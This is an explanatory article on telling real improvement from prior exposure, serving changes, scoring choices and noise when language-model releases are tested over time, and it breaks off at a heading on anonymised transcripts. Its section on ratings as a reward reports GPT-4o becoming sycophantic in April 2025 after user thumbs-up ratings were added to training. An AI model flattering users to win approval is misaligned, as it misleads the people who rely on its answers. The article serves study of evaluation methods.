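# Telling real improvement from prior exposure when a deployed language model is tested release after release

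## What is being compared when two releases are tested?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and replies with text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run the strongest models on their own machines, sell access over the internet, and bring out new versions every few weeks or months. Outsiders cannot look inside these closed models, so they judge progress by putting the same questions to each new release (a version the developer makes available under a name or number) and comparing the results.

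Suppose a mathematician has an unpublished problem. In March she gives it to a model, gets a wrong answer and explains the mistake. The June release also fails, but the September release solves the problem. The model may have become better at mathematics. The company may also have given the September release a tool for running code, or she may have worded the problem more clearly. Perhaps the model had a one-in-four chance of solving it all along. Her explanation from March may also have been included in the September release's training data.

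### What a release consists of

A model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of writing. They then train it further to act as an assistant, using examples of good answers and ratings of its own attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes these stages in this order.

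Each release has a data cutoff, the last date on which the developer collected data used to train it. The cutoff can fall shortly before launch. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure made under the European Union's AI Act, dates the latest data to 6 August 2026 for a model that reached the EU market on 3 September. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives July 2026, the month of that model's release. Both companies also report training on user data (the prompts, files, answers, ratings and corrections that arise when people use a product), within limits that depend partly on each user's settings. The mathematician's March conversation could therefore have been in the training data for a September release. The cutoff can't confirm this, because it is the date of the latest data of any kind and does not show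 how recent the user data was or whose it was.

The same model name can refer to different models at different times. A snapshot is a release whose weights the developer says will not change. An alias is a name that points to whichever snapshot the developer currently serves. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company repointed its alias "chat-latest" on 7 October and again on 24 November, so anyone who tested "chat-latest" in September and in December tested different models. The form of a name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed snapshot.

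Even a snapshot does not hold the whole served system constant. That system includes everything that produces the answer, such as the weights, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the tools, the routing of requests, the numerical precision of the arithmetic and the settings. Anthropic promises constant weights for each model name but warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic around them can change. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights, but Fable has additional safeguards that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. A tester who gave both a hard virology question could see Fable fail and Mythos succeed because of those safeguards, with no difference in the underlying model's knowledge.

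### Exposure and contamination

Most testers use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Exposure means that a test question, its answer or a close variant was in the data that shaped a model. La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Language-Models-as-a-Service* that testing a closed service can itself cause exposure. Running even a new benchmark sends its questions to the company, and if the company trains on prompts, the results of later runs are suspect. They added that searching for exact copies would not settle the matter, since the same information can reach the training data in other words.

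What the model can gain depends on what the tester typed. If the tester typed only the question, the model gets the wording and the subject but no solution. Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023), in *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, regard this as the smaller concern, though they cite evidence that text from the same domain can improve performance on a task even without correct answers. They also note that a company that collects prompts and has people rank or write responses to them may later attach the right answer to the question itself.

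Exposing a question together with its answer is worse than exposing the question alone, because the model can learn to reproduce the pair. Testers supply such pairs when they include worked examples in a prompt or ask a model to grade answers against a key.

A user's correction of a wrong answer is harder to classify as prior exposure, because how much it reveals varies. A simple "wrong" gives away the answer to a yes-or-no question, but on a research problem it rules out only one attempt among many and helps little. A specialist usually says more than that. If the mathematician replied in March that the argument breaks down at the third step and that a different inequality would repair it, the conversation contains her question, the model's error and most of the solution, already in the form of a dialogue, even if she never stated the final answer.

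Contamination is exposure that raises a test score above what the model would achieve on equivalent unseen questions. Not all exposure does this. A model can see a question in training and gain nothing from it. It can also learn a general method from a user's correction and apply it equally well to new problems, which this definition counts as capability regardless of how the company obtained the correction. The mathematician might still feel that her work had been taken, and she might be right, but her complaint is about where the ability came from, not whether it is real.

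### Five parts of a score change

The possible explanations fit into one line:

observed change = capability + served system + prompting and scoring + exposure + sampling noise

Every term is a difference between the two tests, in points, and may be negative.

Capability is what a model can do when prompted and equipped well, as distinct from what it does by default. People began to dispute this distinction in 2023, after researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported that GPT-4's behaviour had shifted within months. The served-system term covers the developer's other changes, such as adding a tool, tightening a filter or fixing a bug. Prompting and scoring cover the tester's choices: the wording of the question, the number of attempts allowed, the program that extracts the final answer from a long reply, and the person or model that marks it. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such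 tests, argues in *Why benchmarking is hard* that these choices affect scores enough to make any two results on the same benchmark hard to compare.

The exposure term is the change in contamination between the two releases. If both releases had learned the answers equally well, the term would be near zero, though both scores would still be too high. Sampling noise is random variation in which questions are chosen and which answers the model gives.

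The line lists the possible explanations so that none is left out, but one pair of scores gives only one equation with five unknowns. A ten-point rise could come entirely from capability, or two points could come from capability, three from a new tool and five from exposure. The two scores alone cannot distinguish these cases. Separating them requires further tests, each designed to hold some of the terms constant.

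The terms can also interact, in which case the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they are changed. In an invented example, the old weights score 60 without a code tool and 63 with it, while the new weights score 62 without the tool and 70 with it. The new weights alone add two points and the tool alone adds three, but together they add ten. The other five come from the combination, perhaps because only the new model writes code good enough to be worth running. An analyst who changes the weights first will credit them with two points and the tool with eight, while one who adds the tool first will credit it with three and the weights with seven, and both calculations are correct.

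Prior exposure to a test's answers can raise a stronger model's score by less than a weaker model's, because the stronger model would miss fewer questions without it. On a test of 100 questions, a model that would solve 90 without having seen them can gain at most 10 points from exposure, while one that would solve 40 can gain up to 60.

The study by Aiyappa and colleagues illustrates all five terms. The task was to decide whether a tweet favours or opposes a target such as Hillary Clinton. Other researchers had tested ChatGPT on a set of these tweets soon after its launch in late 2022. Aiyappa and colleagues repeated the test on the version of 30 January 2023, which scored 12.46 points higher on average, on a scale of 0 to 100. The paid version of 13 February scored 6.1 points above the original result.

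Several things changed between the January and February tests. OpenAI had updated the model, so it may have improved. The February test also used a different product tier. In January the researchers entered many tweets into one chat by hand, while in February a program opened a new chat for each tweet. Because the researchers had already entered the tweets into the service in January, the tweets may have leaked into the updated model's training data. Usage limits meant they asked about each tweet only once, so they could not estimate the noise. Nobody could vary one factor at a time afterward, because OpenAI had withdrawn the older versions. The researchers concluded that their result neither proves nor disproves leakage, and the evidence did not support a stronger conclusion.

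### How much of a ten-point rise could be noise?

Noise is the only term that a tester can estimate from the scores themselves, if she keeps the result for each question and not just the totals. Suppose an old release answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and a new one answers 70 of the same 100. Both releases answered the same 52 questions correctly and missed the same 22. The new release also answered 18 that the old one had missed, and missed 8 that the old one had answered correctly.

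Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the method for such paired data. Score each question +1 if newly right, −1 if newly wrong and 0 if unchanged. The average is 10/100, the ten-point rise. Its standard error, roughly the amount by which the average would typically vary if the tester drew another 100 questions of the same kind and ran everything again, is

√(26 − 10²/100) / 100 = √25 / 100 = 0.05, or 5 points.

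The 26 is the number of questions whose result changed in either direction. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 0.2 to 19.8 points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no improvement to a very large one.

The number of reversals matters as much as the rise. If the new release had gained ten questions and lost none, the standard error would be 3 points. If it had gained 30 and lost 20, the standard error would be 7 points and the interval would include zero. A tester who had only the totals, 60 and 70, would have to treat the two runs as independent, which gives a standard error of 6.7 points and an interval from about −3 to 23.

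Even the paired interval is somewhat too narrow, because it relies on an approximation that works best with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated the simpler case of one model's accuracy on 100 questions and found that intervals labelled 95% contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. In the worked example, the lower end of the interval is only 0.2 points above zero. An exact test, which calculates how often 26 fair coin tosses would split 18 to 8 or more unevenly, gives about 8%, above the customary 5% threshold. The ten-point rise is suggestive, but a careful tester would want more data before trying to explain it.

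More data can mean more questions or more answers to each question. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates data noise, which comes from the sampling of questions, from prediction noise, which arises because a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another. Across a large number of model pairs, Wang found that prediction noise is typically larger than data noise in paired comparisons.

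The variance in the example can be split in the same way. Suppose 32 of the 100 questions are coin tosses for both releases, each right half the time. On average, 8 of them will come out newly right and 8 newly wrong, even though the model has not changed. Add ten questions that the old release always misses and the new one always gets, and the expected result is exactly 18 newly right and 8 newly wrong. The coin tosses account for 16 of the 25 squared points of variance, and the choice of questions accounts for the other 9. If the tester asks each release every question four times and averages the results, the 16 falls to 4. The standard error drops to about 3.6 points, and the interval around the same ten-point rise would run from about 3 to 17. More repetition could not bring the standard error below 3 points, because it does not reduce the variance from the choice of questions.

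Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how freely a model varies its wording. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can move the noise from the answers into the differences between questions. Some models don't allow it either; OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature. The remaining option is to repeat each question, but every repeat sends the question to the company again.

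A tester can check her error bars by comparing one snapshot with itself, since any apparent improvement must come from something other than new weights. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test and cites Solomon Messing, who found that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines were 40 to 60% too small. Related questions are a common cause of undersized error bars. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

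None of this changes the exposure term. If the new release had learned the answers to ten questions, collecting four or even forty responses per question would only measure the inflated score more precisely.

Data noise hardly matters to the mathematician with her single problem, because she cares about that problem and not a population of similar ones, but prediction noise matters a great deal. A model with a one-in-four chance of success on every release will fail on one release and succeed on the next about 19% of the time. Even after ten straight failures, a one-in-four success rate is still just about believable. The case is different when the problem is so hard that the model had almost no chance of solving it. Wang accepts that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem, but says that with hard problems the key is to examine how the solver got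 there and whether the solution seems memorised.

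## What besides ability can change a model's score?

A score difference too large to be noise may still have nothing to do with what the model has learned. The developer can change the system around the model's weights, and the tester can change how she asks or scores the questions. In the best-known case, from 2023, a scoring rule that rejected answers with stray formatting turned an apparent 18-point gain in programming into a 42-point loss.

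### Changes to the served system

The easiest change to overlook is a moved alias, which is an existing model name that now points to a new release. DeepSeek has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counted ten documented releases behind that name over nineteen months. DeepSeek announced the switches in its release notes, so a tester who read them could have marked each one on a chart of her results.

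The choice of host can also change a score, because cloud companies often run models that others developed. A host can save money by quantization, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, and the rounding slightly alters the model's answers. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI discloses the precision at which it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq does not. Microsoft's Azure also applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own service lacks, so a tester who switched from OpenAI's service to Azure between releases would change the filter as well as the model.

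System prompts can change without warning. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which Grok answered users on the social network X with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

Faults are even harder to trace. The fullest public account of them comes from a developer, Anthropic, whose *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic had published it by 17 September, when an incident report on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), recorded the matter as resolved.

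From 5 August, one bug routed some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

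A separate mistake on 25 August corrupted the output of some servers. The model occasionally produced very unlikely tokens (fragments of text, often words or parts of words), such as Thai characters in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in a program. This fault could affect Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The remaining bug involved numerical precision. A Claude model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks at random among the likelier ones. Some steps ran in 16-bit arithmetic and others in 32-bit, so they could give different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from consideration. Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. They removed it in late August, believing they had fixed the underlying problem, but this exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut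 sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and certain numbers of simultaneous requests. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other models.

The model's weights stayed the same throughout, but its benchmark score could have changed. Suppose accuracy was 70% on correctly routed requests and 35% on misrouted ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the expected score falls by about 0.3 points, too little to notice. With 16% misrouted, it falls by 5.6 points, roughly one standard error in the earlier 100-question comparison. A tester who ran a benchmark at the end of August and again in October could have mistaken the routing repair for an improvement in the model.

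The harm was also uneven across users, which the averages don't show. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, the follow-ups probably would too. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. In a test made of long conversations, such errors cluster, which widens the true error bars just as related questions do.

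Anthropic's own evaluations did not catch the problem. The company blames noisy tests, the model's ability to recover from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules that limited engineers' access to users' conversations. It also denies ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. An outside tester who had put the same questions to the same snapshot on both platforms would have had a chance of noticing a problem with one of them.

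### How outsiders detect a silent change

Rerunning a benchmark is a slow and costly way to watch for changes. In 2025, a project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues wanted a method cheap enough to run every hour on hundreds of services.

Their method uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens. Some services return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities along with the text. If an update moves the probability of "The" from 61% to 58%, the model will usually write "The" both before and after, so a reader of the text alone would see no difference, but comparing the log-probabilities would reveal the change immediately.

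The tracker sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of reply. It repeats the request, because the numbers fluctuate a little even when nobody has changed anything: a chip processes many users' requests together, the mix affects the arithmetic, and successive requests may land on different machines. Later the tracker collects a second set of replies of the same size. It averages each token's log-probability within each set and then computes

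S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens that appeared, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i in the earlier and later sets. If two tokens averaged −0.50 and −1.20 before, and −0.62 and −1.10 after, then S = (0.12 + 0.10)/2 = 0.11.

To test whether 0.11 exceeds the usual fluctuation, the tracker pools all the replies, splits them at random into two new sets and recomputes S, repeating this many times. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give 0.11 or more, the p-value is 0.003 and ordinary fluctuation is a poor explanation.

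Chauvin and colleagues first tested log-probability tracking on models they had altered themselves, so they knew which ones had changed. They made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models, 290 in all, by training the model a little further, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that comparing the original with an altered model yields a larger S than comparing the original with itself. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeating 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing, a rival method that compares samples of text.

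The 95% intervals for the tracker (0.864 to 0.958) and the algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944) overlap considerably, so the tracker may not be more accurate overall. It is clearly cheaper, though. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly sampling would cost $0.14 with the tracker, $146 with Model Equality Testing and $332 with the algebra questions. The tracker was also far better at detecting some kinds of small change. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, compared with one in 16 for the algebra questions and half of the weights for Model Equality Testing. All the methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a common, economical form of further training that changes the weights very little.

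The researchers then watched 189 real endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company) every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. They had no list of true changes to check against, so they flagged a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints.

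| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of observation | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, although users might expect them to be the most stable because their weights are public. When the researchers asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

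No change was detected at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is evidence of stability, within limits. If detectable changes occur at random at a steady rate, finding none in 6.9 years of combined observation puts that rate at no more than about 0.43 a year per endpoint, at 95% confidence. The other providers averaged about one a year. But the high detection threshold would have missed small changes, and the method works only where a service returns log-probabilities, as 23% of the endpoints that responded on the marketplace OpenRouter did. The result also does not cover the ChatGPT app, where OpenAI can change the system prompt and tools without changing the endpoints that programmers use.

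A detected change does not necessarily affect accuracy. At one Chutes endpoint, the tokens' spellings changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because someone had superficially changed the table that converts text into tokens.

For services that return only text, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a two-sample test. The auditor collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the service, and the same number from a trusted reference. For any two answers to the same prompt, she counts the positions at which they have the same token. She then computes

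distance = agreement within sample 1 + agreement within sample 2 − 2 × agreement between the samples

using average counts. If two answers from the same sample typically agree at 12 positions, but answers from different samples agree at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. Reshuffling the answers shows whether a distance of 6 could easily arise by chance. With ten answers per prompt the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, meaning that it caught such a change about three times in four.

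In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven produced text that differed detectably from the output of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints' output differed more from that of the published weights than an entirely different model's would have. The size of the difference was only a moderate guide to the effect on scores, explaining about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on a programming benchmark.

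With a closed model, the auditor has no published weights to use as a reference. She can only compare the service with her own earlier samples from it, so she must have started collecting them before the change. In trials by Chauvin and colleagues, a model had to be damaged considerably before the test reliably detected it, so a result showing no change is weak evidence that the served system has stayed the same.

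A newer method makes it cheaper to track changes in a model when only its text output is available. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. They then set the temperature close to zero, which makes the model choose the likelier token nearly every time unless the two are tied. If an update raises one token's score, the raw number from which the model computes its probability, by 0.01, then at a temperature of 1 its probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, too small a change to detect in a few dozen replies. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, and the model all but stops alternating between the two answers.

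The researchers found such prompts easily on most services, usually with fewer than 1,500 requests. They tried the method on 131 endpoints and estimated that it costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-best text-only method. The method depends on a near-zero temperature, which is a drawback now that some leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, do not let users set one.

Testers who reach a model through a reseller may get a different model altogether. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports Model Equality Testing on three unofficial resellers. At one, the outputs of the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 were both statistically distinguishable from the official models' outputs on two benchmarks.

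None of these methods can identify the cause of a score change by itself. Two releases with different names will nearly always give different outputs, so detecting a difference between them adds no information. The methods are useful for checking that each release stayed the same during testing. Even then, an alarm does not show whether the cause was new weights, a new system prompt or a new type of chip, or by how many points the change affected the score.

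### What companies disclose

Outsiders would have less to work out for themselves if companies published their changes. In *Silent Updates* (August 2026), Abraham and Bucknall used public documents and ordinary access to the services to score nine developers and seven hosts on how fully they disclose changes. The developers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

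All nine developers offer version-specific model names, and eight keep a public changelog, though the changelogs mostly record launches and prices. Fewer than half of the developers document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, and only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. None of the seven that run both a chatbot and a programming interface discloses which snapshot the chatbot is using, so someone who tests a model in the chatbot cannot say exactly which snapshot she tested.

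No developer gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one in its published evaluations. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while programmers request dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not connect them. Anthropic came closest, by stating that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its results on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. A tester who compares her own score for a new release with the developer's published score for an old one may be comparing systems that differ in more than release date.

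One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so individual points are open to argument. The names are confusing enough that one passage in the paper counts "claude-sonnet-4-6", a fixed snapshot, among the aliases. The central finding does not depend on such details, because the researchers searched for one feature at every developer and found it at none.

Better disclosure is technically possible. Replicate, a hosting service, labels each deployed model with a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so a tester who records the code can later confirm that the model is identical. Contracts are another obstacle, since six of the nine developers have terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses broadly enough to discourage it.

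### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

A developer can also change how a model behaves without much changing what it can do, and the tester's marking rules then determine whether the score rises or falls. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the classic example. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of both GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on the same prompts.

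OpenAI had labelled both snapshots with their dates, so the study did not uncover a silent update, though people still cite it as if it had. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), for example, describes the study's programming result as a drop "without any version change".

The first version of "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?", from July 2023, reported that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number is prime had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, which the company denied, and the figures seemed to confirm their suspicion.

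In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noted that all 500 test numbers were prime, so a program that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100%. They then tried 500 composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers. The model's habitual guess had changed, with the March snapshot almost always answering "prime" and the June snapshot almost always answering "composite". In their view, neither could really test for primality. The March snapshot wrote out a convincing procedure, listing every prime it would need to divide by, but gave an answer without doing the divisions.

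Chen and colleagues revised the paper within weeks. They added 500 composites of their own, and GPT-4's measured accuracy now fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The new figures support much of the criticism. In June, GPT-4 called 98.7% of all the numbers composite. It correctly classified 99.8% of the composites and 2.4% of the primes, for an average of 51.1%. A program that always answered "composite" would have scored 50%.

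If GPT-4 still judged 97.6% of the primes correctly in March, it must have been right about some 70% of the composites to score 84.0% overall. That seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who found that it nearly always answered "prime", but probably the two sets of composites were not equally hard. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30 so that the model could not take shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. A model that recognised only these would get about 67% of the composites right. The closeness to 70% may be a coincidence, but because this shortcut could produce nearly the same score, the 84.0% is poor evidence that GPT-4 could test difficult numbers.

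The revision made a better case on other grounds. The prompts asked the model to think step by step, and in June GPT-4 had stopped doing so. Its average reply to a prime-number question shrank from 638 characters to 4. Chen and colleagues ran the questions again without the request for steps, and did the same for a second task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits leads to 1. For 13, 1 + 9 = 10, and then 1 + 0 = 1.)

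| GPT-4 accuracy | Answer only | Asked for steps |
|---|---|---|
| Primes, March | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| Primes, June | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| Happy numbers, March | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| Happy numbers, June | 32.0% | 35.2% |

The happy-number results are the stronger evidence, because the correct answer is a count, which a model cannot produce by habitually answering "yes". Performance on an identical prompt fell by 48 points, nearly all of it because the June snapshot did not follow the instruction to show its working. When neither snapshot wrote out any steps, the June one did slightly better. The study did not establish whether a different wording would have made the June snapshot show its working again.

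Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right about GPT-4's capability, as distinct from its default behaviour. In October, after the revision, they still saw no evidence that the model had lost any capability (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023). Chen and colleagues were also right that the product had changed in ways that mattered to its users. Zou told Fortune (2023) that the paper's main message was that "these large language model drifts do happen", and the criticism did not undermine that claim. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a frustrated user gains little from hearing that a different prompt would still bring out the old ability.

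In the programming test, a marking rule more plainly decided the result. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 50 recent problems from the practice site LeetCode, asked for "the code only" and sent each reply straight to the site's automatic judge. The success rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June snapshot had begun to put formatting marks around its code that make it display neatly in a chat window, and the judge rejected the marked-up code as invalid. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test penalised the model for trying to be helpful. For the revision, Chen and colleagues stripped out the extra text and resubmitted the code. The March rate stayed at 52% and the June rate rose to 70%.

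So the same replies support either a 42-point loss or an 18-point gain. The loss is far too large to be noise and is a fair measure of how well the model followed the instruction. The gain is a better measure of programming skill, but it means only that the model solved 35 of the 50 problems instead of 26. If the two runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −1 to 37 points. The revision therefore provides no evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming, and only weak evidence that it had improved.

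Capitalisation had an even larger effect elsewhere in the study. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a yes-or-no answer in square brackets, it complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, largely because it had begun to capitalise the word inside the brackets.

A strict format requirement can also make a model appear to improve. Chen and colleagues connected GPT-4 to LangChain, a software framework, so that it could search Wikipedia to answer questions that require several facts. Its success rate rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In at least one case, the March snapshot had found the correct answer, but LangChain returned an error because the reply wasn't in the required format. A tester who looked only at the success rates would have concluded that GPT-4 had become much better at research.

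### Settings that a tester must hold fixed

Today's models come with more settings than GPT-4 had, and changing a setting can look much like changing the model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask models to make trivial choices, such as picking a letter, a number or a colour, and compare how often each option comes up. With 250 requests, costing less than five cents, they could usually tell 16 recent models apart. But the test could also flag a difference when only the configuration had changed, and for some models even a minor change was enough.

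Reasoning effort is probably the setting that most affects scores on hard problems. Many current models work through a problem at length before they answer, and the user can often choose how much of this they do. The same March snapshot of GPT-4 scored 27.0% on happy-number questions without written steps and 83.6% with them, which suggests how large the effect can be. A tester who leaves the setting at its default may be comparing a release that works briefly with one that works for a long time. Choosing "high" for both helps, but the developer decides what "high" means for each release. Recording the number of tokens each release used shows whether the newer one used more, and a tester can then also compare the two at similar token counts.

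The number of attempts needs the same care. Suppose a model has a one-in-four chance of answering each question correctly. With one attempt per question its expected score is 25%. If the tester gives it four attempts and counts a question as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is

1 − (3/4)⁴ = 68%

with no change in the model. Nor can anyone convert one kind of score into the other from the total alone. A model that gets half the questions right half the time, and never solves the rest, also averages 25% on single attempts, but with four attempts it reaches only 47%. The tester needs the result of every attempt on every question. She should also record who picks the final answer, because in real use somebody has to recognise the one good attempt among the three bad ones.

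Agent software lets a model use tools by passing its commands to a search engine or a code runner and returning the results. As the LangChain example shows, it can reject correct work. Keeping the old software for a new release holds the test constant but may handicap the new model if its developer trained it to write commands in another form. Updating the software along with the model gives each release software that suits it, but then a change in score could come from either the model or the software. Testing both releases with both versions of the software separates the two effects. This gives four scores, as in the earlier example of the code tool, but is possible only while the developer still offers the old model snapshot.

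Some products also carry notes from one chat into the next, and a tester should turn this memory off so that her earlier corrections do not reach the model during the test.

A model with web access may find the test question and its answer online. This is not exposure in the sense used here, since the answer need never have been in the training data, but it can raise the score just as much. Precautions against exposure do not prevent it. Chen and colleagues chose LeetCode problems whose first public solutions dated from December 2022, to reduce the chance that GPT-4 had trained on them. A model taking the same test today with a search tool could look those solutions up, however early its data cutoff. To measure what a model can do unaided, the tester has to switch web access off. If the task requires web access, she can save every page the model opened and set aside the questions whose answers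 appeared there.

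## How can a user's conversation reach a later model?

A conversation can affect a later model's answers even if nobody copies all of it into a training set. The mathematician's March chat contained her problem, the model's wrong proof and her repair of the third step. A training example made from that chat could include all of the mathematics, but a rating of the chat would convey almost none of it. The privacy setting that would have kept the chat from influencing a later model also depends on whether it was used as a rating or a training example.

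### Memory

A conversation can reach a later model through memory, without any training. With ChatGPT's memory on, the September release might receive a note about the mathematician's repaired inequality along with her question. The note would not be in the model's weights, so a colleague who asked the same question from another account would not get its help.

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* lists memory and model training as separate settings, so turning off training does not turn off memory. Temporary chats do not create memories and are not used for training, but a personalised temporary chat can still use existing memories. A tester who wants to exclude those memories has to turn off personalisation before the chat begins.

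### Ratings as a reward

Users' ratings can change a model's weights through reinforcement learning. The developer's software gives each of the model's trial replies a numerical reward and adjusts the weights to make higher-reward replies more likely. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can supply part of that reward.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes together had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025).

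An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a blunt, correct reply 0.8 and a flattering, slightly worse one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the total reward is

main signal + w × user rating

then the blunt reply wins when w is 0. At w = 0.5 the totals are 1.05 and 1.15, and training favours flattery. The switch comes at w = 0.25, even though nobody has changed the main signal.

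OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model handled memory and added fresher data, and the company thought each change might have contributed, so nobody can say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The case does show that OpenAI used ratings from ordinary users to train a model it then served to the public.

Ratings also influence which models the public gets. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a promising candidate to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage. A choice between two finished candidates carries at most one bit from all those users combined, so it can't pass on a user's proof.

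A thumbs-down on the mathematician's March chat would likewise show only that the reply was bad. But under the rules in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a rating allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. A tester who marks each wrong answer with a thumbs-down may therefore be allowing the company to train on the test questions.

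### Transcripts without names

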